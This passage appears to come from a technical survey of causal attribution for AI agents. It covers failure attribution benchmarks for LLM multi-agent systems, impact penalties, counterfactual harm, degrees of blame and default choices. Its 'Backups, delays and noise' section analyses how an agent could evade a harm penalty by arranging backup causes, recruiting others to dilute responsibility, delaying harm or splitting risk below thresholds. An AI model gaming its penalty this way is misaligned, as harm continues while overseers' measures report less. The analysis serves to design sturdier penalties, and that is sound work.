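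The benchmark defines a *decisive error* as one whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If there are several, the earliest counts. This is a but-for test, and its result in cases of overdetermination depends on what happens after the correction. For example, one agent might misread a date and another might later make an unrelated arithmetic mistake, where either mistake alone would ruin the answer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets the rest of the run unfold after the correction. The arithmetic mistake may still occur, in which case neither error is decisive. Zhang and colleagues instead make the later steps correct too, so the misread date is decisive. Read literally, their rule would also count a harmless early slip as decisive, because correcting it would also correct every later step.

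Choosing the earliest error also differs from the legal approach. If a planner gives a bad instruction and another agent knowingly carries it out, the benchmark attributes the failure to the planner, while a court might hold that the second agent's choice broke the chain of causation.

Later work changed how researchers obtain the labels. Who&When Pro, as *ReCast* (2026) describes it, contains 12,326 failures made by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping the runs that then failed. This gives firmer evidence of causation than an expert's reading of a log. It also leaves out cases like the two unrelated mistakes, because every run would have succeeded without the inserted error. Even so, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these failures have more than one acceptable answer.

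The record's contents also matter. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark that includes the agents' inputs and context as well as their outputs. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reported gains of up to 76.5% from these full records.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that many methods define causes by what would have happened under an alternative but never run it, and instead have a language model read the log and guess. They want researchers to restore the system to the moment in question, change one thing and let it continue. They cite ChainSWE, a benchmark for coding agents that makes a comparison of this kind. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier fixes.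 Someone who read only the log of the later attempts could easily blame the later agent for damage it inherited.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) comes close to what they ask for. It treats a run as a structural causal model, resamples a step from the same agent's policy, continues the run and measures how the probability of each outcome changes. This gives the step's general effect but doesn't show whether correcting the step would have rescued this particular run. So far, its tests against known answers have used only two artificial causal models.

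Restoring a system exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot matched one another in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not recorded the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original. The final scores had matched even before this fix, so comparing scores alone would not have revealed that the restored runs used different random numbers.

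## Whether causal attribution can serve as a penalty on an agent

A penalty is meant to change what an agent does, but the agent has to choose its act before anyone can know what the act caused. This suggests that a designer may not need to identify actual causes.

### The argument from planning

The argument has four steps:

1. When an agent chooses an act, chance has not yet settled the outcome.
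2. The agent can therefore compare acts only by their expected penalties.
3. An act's expected penalty depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes it might produce.
4. The difference between those probabilities and the ones under a baseline is the act's general effect.

If all four are right, a penalty on general effects gives a planning agent all the information it can use. In *Door*, opening the door raises the chance of breakage from 0.4 to 0.5. If the vase is worth 10, a penalty of 1 for opening the door gives the robot the right incentive. A designer could instead apply a penalty of 2 only if the vase breaks after the robot has opened the door. The expected penalty is still 0.5 × 2 = 1, and nobody has to decide whether the open door broke this particular vase.

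### Impact incentives

Causal influence diagrams make this view more precise. They show an agent's decision, its utility (the quantities it tries to maximise) and other variables, with arrows from causes to effects. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses them to work out which variables an agent would try to control. In its example, a lecturer who wants good test results decides whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has a reason to control attendance, because the decision affects attendance and attendance affects the results. An agent can have such an incentive only if the diagram contains a chain of arrows from the decision through the variable to the utility.

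No such chain runs through the vase in *Door*, since breaking it does nothing for the delivery. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, therefore adds the *impact incentive*, which covers side effects as well. Let $W^{\pi}(\varepsilon)$ be the value of a variable $W$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$ and the noise is $\varepsilon$, and let $\pi_0$ be a baseline policy. In slightly simplified form, the agent has an incentive to impact $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

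$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(W^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W^{\pi_0}(\varepsilon)\big)\big] > c,$$

where $\delta$ is a measure of distance and $c$ is a threshold. A diagram allows an impact incentive whenever the decision affects both $W$ and the utility, even through separate chains. Opening the door affects the delivery through one chain and the vase through another, so the diagram of *Door* allows one. Whether the incentive is present depends on the numbers.

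This definition compares the two policies under the same noise, so it depends on the mechanism. If $\delta$ is 1 when the vase breaks under one policy and survives under the other, the expected distance is 0.1 with one gust, 0.5 with independent draws and 0.9 with the east and west winds. Carey points out that a designer can avoid this problem by comparing probability distributions instead, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For *Door* it is

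$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} \approx 0.02$$

under all three mechanisms, and experiments with the door can estimate it. A penalty of this kind uses only general effects.

Carey also notes that an impact penalty gives the agent an incentive to control a variable it previously had no incentive to control. For example, a recommender system penalized for changing users' opinions will try to keep those opinions near the baseline. If the designer only wants to stop deliberate manipulation, Carey suggests rewarding the system for the clicks users would have made if their opinions had not changed. The system then gains nothing by changing opinions, though they may still drift as a side effect.

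### Where the argument breaks down

In *Two Spills*, each robot's general effect is zero if the other is certain to spill its fluid. Some uncertainty about the other robot does not remove the problem. If the other spills with probability $q$, a robot's own spill adds $1-q$ to the chance that the fish die. If the fish are worth 10 and a detour reduces the robot's reward by 3, the robot will still spill whenever $q$ is above 0.7.

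Under the Shapley value, a robot that spills has an expected penalty of $10 - 5q$, which is always more than it would lose by taking the detour. The robot still plans with expected penalties that depend only on probabilities, but these penalties no longer measure the difference its own act makes.

A penalty may also depend on what would have happened on the same occasion if the robot had acted differently. Suppose the designer penalizes the robot only for broken vases that would have survived with the door shut. How often the robot is penalized then depends on the mechanism that produces the outcomes as well as the probabilities of breakage with the door open and shut. To plan for this penalty, the robot needs the probability of each pair of outcomes, one with the door open and one with it shut. A designer could use such a penalty against a robot that keeps a clumsy visitor out but breaks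 the vase itself just as often, which leaves the probability of breakage unchanged.

Training and audits assign penalties after the random outcome has occurred. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and comes to favour those with the best average reward. Because an average estimates an expectation, much of the argument still applies. If the designer penalizes the agent for every broken vase, the average penalty is 0.5 vases with the door open and 0.4 with it shut, so the difference is 0.1, which is correct. But the agent can then also reduce its penalty by preventing breakages that have nothing to do with it.

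Attribution can speed up learning even when the agent only learns an average. Penalizing every breakage makes learning slow, because most breakages would have happened anyway. If the same gust decides what happens with the door open and with it closed, and a simulator records that gust, the designer can penalize only the breakages that opening the door added, which follow 10% of openings. The average difference in penalty between opening the door and leaving it closed is still 0.1, but the penalties vary much less, so the agent needs about a fifth as many trials to detect the difference equally reliably.

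An auditor judges what an agent did and doesn't have to choose an action. The owner of a broken vase may want to know whether to repair the robot or the shelf, and can't tell which from a general effect of 0.1. An agent that expects an audit also has to plan for the auditor's attribution rule.

Even expected penalties can be questioned. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares a policy that is certain to harm one particular person with a policy that gives each of $n$ people a $1/n$ chance of the same harm. The expected harm is the same, but many people find it worse to single out a victim. The paper suggests reweighting the probabilities and adding a penalty when an identifiable group suffers disproportionately. An agent could calculate both adjustments before acting, so it could still plan with penalties that are not simple expected values.

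### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build a comparison on the same occasion into a penalty. They compare an act $a$ with a default act $\bar a$, such as giving no treatment. Let $y$ be the actual outcome, $Y_{\bar a}$ the outcome under the default act, and $U$ the utility of an outcome to the person affected. In simplified notation, the harm is

$$h(a,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\big(0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\big).$$

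The harm an act causes a person is the amount, if any, by which they would have been better off under the default act, averaged over the random factors consistent with what happened. Benefit is the amount, if any, by which they would have been worse off under the default act, averaged in the same way.

In *Door*, let the default be to leave the door shut, and let the vase be worth 1 intact and 0 broken. If the robot opens the door and the vase breaks, the harm equals the probability of necessity. Before the robot acts, the expected harm of opening the door is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the mechanism, and the expected benefit is 0, 0.2 or 0.4 respectively. Benefit minus harm is −0.1 in every case. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the act and the default. The general effect is therefore benefit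 minus harm, and it can be the same for mechanisms that differ greatly in how much harm they involve.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, but doctors prefer the first. If the allergy is independent of a patient's ability to fight off the disease, half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered untreated. The expected harm of treatment 2 is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, while treatment 1 has none.

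To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues replace the utility with

$$V = U - \lambda h,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much extra weight harm gets. With $\lambda = 1$, treatment 1 is worth 0.8 and treatment 2 is worth 0.7.

A penalty on harm can lead to behaviour that a penalty on risk cannot. In another example from the same paper, an assistant manages an investment whose return has an average of \$100 and a standard deviation of \$100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the original \$80, or make a clever trade that adds \$10 for certain. An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20. An assistant with a penalty on variance never makes the clever trade, however large the penalty, because it can reduce variance by shrinking or cancelling the investment. The variance penalty counts the market's fluctuations as if the assistant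 had caused them. With a large enough penalty on harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, the assistant makes the trade.

### Agents that lack counterfactuals

Richens and colleagues call an objective *factual* if it depends only on the circumstances, the act and the outcome. They call an act *strictly harmful* if some other act has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Their theorem assumes that, for the default act and two other acts, the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of the others. Under this assumption, for any factual objective, the way acts produce outcomes can change so that maximising the objective can lead to a strictly harmful act, even if the agent retrains after the change. Maximising $U - \lambda h$, where $U$ is utility, $h$ is harm and $\lambda$ is positive, never leads to a strictly harmful act.

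The proof can be illustrated with two houses. In each house, a robot can open the front door or the side door, and either raises the chance of breakage from 0.4 to 0.5. In the first house, the front door works like the single gust and the side door like the two winds, so their expected harms are 0.1 and 0.5. In the second house, these are reversed. A factual objective ranks the doors the same way in both houses, because the probabilities of outcomes are the same. If it ranks one door higher, that door is strictly harmful in one of the houses. If it ranks them equally, the robot may open the more harmful door in both.

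The theorem shows that probabilities of outcomes are not enough for every penalty a designer might want. It proves that a bad change exists, but does not show that one is likely. In the example, even a robot that uses counterfactuals could not tell which house it was in from anything it could observe about doors and breakages, so it would have to get the causal model from somewhere else.

Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on the harm if the model is unknown. The chance that a treatment kills someone who would otherwise have recovered cannot exceed either the chance of dying with the treatment or the chance of recovering without it. In their example, this bound is 0.2 for both treatments. Using it guards against hidden harm but makes the two treatments look equal again.

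They also calculated doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, using a model fitted to the results of randomised trials. The outcome was the improvement in a patient's symptoms, and the default was no drug. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. A dose with 2% less average improvement had 90% less expected harm.

Penalising variance also lowered the dose at first. Richens and colleagues then changed the model so that untreated patients' symptoms varied widely and higher doses made them more stable. In the changed model, the variance penalty led to a dose that helped patients less on average and caused more harm than the dose that maximised improvement.

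The 90% figure assumes that part of the random variation in a patient's symptoms would be the same with and without the drug, so it cancels out when harm is calculated. The trials cannot test this assumption. If this variation were independent in the two cases, more patients would count as harmed, and a slightly lower dose would probably prevent a much smaller share of the harm. The calculation also leaves out any side effects beyond changes in the measured symptoms.

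### Harm relative to a default outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility $d$ in place of a default act. An act harms someone if

1. the actual outcome has a utility below $d$, and
2. for some alternative act, choosing the actual act instead caused this outcome instead of a better one.

"Caused" here follows the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, which allows us to hold other variables at their actual values. For each alternative with a better outcome, *Quantifying Harm* takes the lower of $d$ and that outcome's utility, then subtracts the actual utility. The amount of harm is the largest of these differences.

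In *Second Robot*, suppose the default is an intact vase. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, only A is a cause of the breakage, so A harmed the owner and B did not. Under the basic definition of counterfactual harm, with staying in the dock as the default act, A did no harm, because B would have broken the vase anyway. Richens and colleagues also define a version that counts only effects along chosen causal paths. Under that version, A's harm is 1 if we ignore A's effect on B.

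Richens and colleagues think we need both versions. They describe a thief who steals \$1 from someone just before a more skilful thief can steal \$2, and a person who shoots a prisoner to spare them death by torture. The two stories have the same causal model, but the thief seems to have harmed the victim, while the shooter arguably did not harm the prisoner. Following only the direct path gives the expected verdict for the thief, and following every path gives it for the shooter. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who can choose the paths can tailor the result.

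Their own definition deals with such cases by adding *strict harm*, which also requires that the alternative act would not actually have led to something worse. For example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver, Bob, less severely than a collision would have. If we hold fixed that the cars did not collide, Bob would have been unhurt if his car had not steered into the fence, so the car harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because without that turn the cars would have collided. Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he could have avoided both the fence and the other car. If the model includes this option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

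Failures to help are a harder test for both accounts. If Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs, Robin is worse off than he would have been with them, but Batman has not harmed him. Both accounts can reach this verdict. Richens and colleagues do so by taking the default act to be keeping the clubs, and Beckers and colleagues by taking the default utility to be Robin's utility without them. If Robin were Batman's caddy and Batman had always bought him clubs at the start of each season, both accounts could change the default and count the omission as harm.

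The accounts differ when someone other than the agent does the damage. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and that Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. On an account that uses a default utility, Eve's robbery is a harm only if the default is higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But Bob would also have been better off if Alice had given him her clubs, so on that account Alice harmed him too.

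The same thing happens if robot B breaks a vase while a third robot, which could have moved the vase to safety, stays in its dock. If the default outcome is an intact vase, the idle robot counts as having harmed the owner. A penalty on such harm would give every robot a reason to guard every vase. A designer could set a different default for each robot, but would then have to decide which robots had a duty to the owner to keep the vase intact.

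The accounts also disagree about the two treatments. *Quantifying Harm* takes a cured patient as the default and compares each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 2 harms all the patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms the 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of patients who die after it but would have survived treatment 2. The table extends this reasoning to giving no treatment, which harms everyone who dies untreated but could have survived one of the treatments.

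| Choice | Share who die | Harm relative to no treatment | Harm relative to a cured patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.50 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Beckers and colleagues argue that "no treatment" is a bad default because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that medicine normally measures a drug's harms against a placebo. If a treatment is less effective than another for some patients, we usually say that it benefits them less, not that it harms them. The comparison with a placebo is closer to what the designer of an impact measure wants, which is to limit what the agent changes. The measure would still need to be combined with a task reward to make the agent treat anyone.

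### Whether any default is neutral

The choice of default can change which act looks less harmful, even when the possible outcomes and their probabilities stay the same. *Quantifying Harm* considers a patient who can take medication for a utility of 0.5, or have surgery that gives a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if the patient dies. Suppose the chance of death is 0.1. If the default is perfect health, with a utility of 1, medication has a harm of 0.5 and surgery has an expected harm of 0.1. If the patient has got used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication has no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.05.

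A designer could use usual practice as the default and measure it without making any value judgement, but the agent's own behaviour can change what is usual. Beckers and colleagues note that a waiter who gets no tip seems to be harmed in the United States, where tips are expected, but not in parts of Europe where they are not. If a robot broke a vase every morning, breaking vases would become its usual practice, and that should not excuse the robot.

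Default acts have the same difficulty. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the right drug and causes a rare allergic reaction. If the default act is to follow medical guidelines, the doctor counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that here we should compare with no treatment. That comparison gives the right verdict, but someone has to know which comparison is appropriate.

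No default seems to be free of value judgements, but inaction requires fewer of them. An engineer can define a no-op without knowing what anyone values, and can choose it once, before the task begins, without deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. Using inaction to excuse an agent is still a value judgement. For example, it would excuse a nursing robot that ignores its patients.

### Blame for a harm nobody could foresee

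Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame* takes account of what an agent believed. It is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considers possible:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_i P(i) \times (\text{degree of responsibility in situation } i).$$

Halpern illustrates the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If a marksman is wrongly sure that he has the live bullet, his degree of blame by his own beliefs is 1, although he did not cause the death.

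In *Two Spills*, a robot that spills has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the other robot does not spill and 1/2 if it does. If the robot expects the other to spill with probability $q$, its degree of blame for spilling is its expected degree of responsibility, $1 - q/2$. At $q = 1$ its blame is 1/2, but its general effect is zero. The robot can calculate its blame before it acts, so a planning agent can use actual causes without knowing the random outcomes in advance.

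Suppose a robot gently shuts a door, and the vibration shatters a vase with a flaw that no inspection could have found. The vase would otherwise have survived, so the robot's degree of responsibility is 1. Its blame before acting was one in a million if it knew that one vase in a million has such a flaw, and zero if it had never considered the possibility. Nobody could have known more about this vase, so judging the robot by what it should have believed gives almost the same result.

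After the accident, a robot that knows about the flaw has a degree of blame of 1. If the robot's beliefs are accurate, the average penalty is the same whether the designer penalizes it by a millionth of the loss every time it shuts a door or by the whole loss once in a million times. The choice matters if the robot's beliefs are wrong. For example, a robot with no concept of hidden flaws will have zero blame before acting however many vases break, so it will never learn from a penalty based on those beliefs.

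Such a penalty also rewards ignorance. Halpern describes a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame for the patient's death is zero if judged by what the doctor actually believed, but high if judged by what the doctor should have known from the medical literature. A designer can remove the reward for ignorance by using the second standard, but then has to decide what a robot ought to find out before acting.

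### Backups, delays and noise

An agent that takes an attribution rule into account when planning may find ways to lower its penalty without reducing the harm. The examples in this section follow from the definitions, not from experiments with trained agents.

An agent could escape such a penalty by arranging a backup cause. Suppose robot A sends robot B along its own path, then sets out ahead of B and breaks a vase. B would have broken the vase if A had not set out, and A would still have broken it if A had not sent B, so a but-for test of each act by itself excuses both. Comparing everything A did with A doing nothing from the start closes this loophole, because B would have stayed in its dock if A had done nothing. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition also closes it, because it can hold fixed the fact that B never hit the vase.

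A penalty based on degree of responsibility can reward an agent for arranging backups, even when no cause preempts another. Suppose a robot pours a lethal dose into the pond and persuades nine others to do the same. If the model contains only the ten spills, the robot's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/10. If the model also contains the persuasion, undoing that one act stops the other nine spills, so the degree is 1/2. In both models, recruiting others lowers the penalty for the robot's own spill.

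A penalty can also be lower when the harm is delayed. Richens and colleagues extend their penalty to MDPs by comparing the reward for the next state at each step with the reward the default action would have brought. Like the stepwise baseline without rollouts, this comparison misses the harm if a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls several steps later.

A delay also allows time for other accidents. If other causes break 1% of the intact vases each day, about 63% will be broken within 100 days. A robot that makes a vase certain to break by day 100 adds only 37 percentage points to the chance that it is broken by then. Some reduction in the penalty is fair, because the owner may have the vase in the meantime, but a penalty based only on the final state does not account for how long the owner had it.

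Noise can make it unlikely that any act is decisive. Suppose ten robots each spill a lethal dose with probability 0.5, independently. The fish survive only if no robot spills, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. A robot's spill is decisive only if none of the other nine robots spills, which has a 1 in 512 chance. If the fish are worth 10, difference rewards penalize the ten robots by a total of about 0.1 on average, even though the expected loss is almost 10. The Shapley value would divide the full loss among the robots that spilled.

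Rules with a threshold encourage an agent to divide a large risk into small ones. Under the doubling-of-risk rule, an agent is liable for an act only if it more than doubles the chance of harm. A robot could raise the chance that a vase breaks from 0.01 to over 0.6 in six acts, each of which almost doubles the chance. If the auditor compares each act with the situation just before it, the robot avoids any penalty.

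### The search for causes and the choice of model

Checking for actual causes can take a lot of computation. Beckers and colleagues note that deciding whether something is a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition is *DP-complete*. A DP problem combines two searches, one that must succeed and one that must fail. Here, the first is for a witness, and the second is for a smaller part of the candidate cause that also has a witness. If the candidate is a single act, the second search is unnecessary, but the first may still have to try every set of other variables, and 30 other variables form over a billion sets.

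Deciding whether an act caused harm, in Beckers and colleagues' sense, is at least as hard. They expect this difficulty to matter little in practice because most models of harm will have few variables, each with few possible values. Richens and colleagues disagree, pointing out that even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of acts and outcomes. A model of one vase in a hall is certainly small enough to check, but a software agent's log with thousands of steps might not be.

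Both accounts of harm also assume the causal model is known. A penalty on counterfactual harm is therefore most practical in a simulator, where the designer has both the equations and the noise. Outside a simulator, someone has to supply the equations. Richens and colleagues cite work in which neural networks learn approximate causal models, for example of brain scans, but warn that an agent using a mistaken model to avoid harm can still cause it.

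People also choose models for different purposes. Halpern imagines a drunk 18-year-old who dies in a car crash. A road engineer may focus on the sharp curve, a politician on the legal drinking age and a psychologist on a recent breakup. Each model may help prevent future crashes, so he sees this flexibility as an advantage. The flexibility is a weakness if the penalty depends on which model is chosen. The robot that persuaded nine others to poison the pond could reduce its degree of responsibility from 1/2 to 1/10 by leaving the persuasion out of the model. Someone other than the agent should therefore choose the model, preferably before anything has gone wrong.
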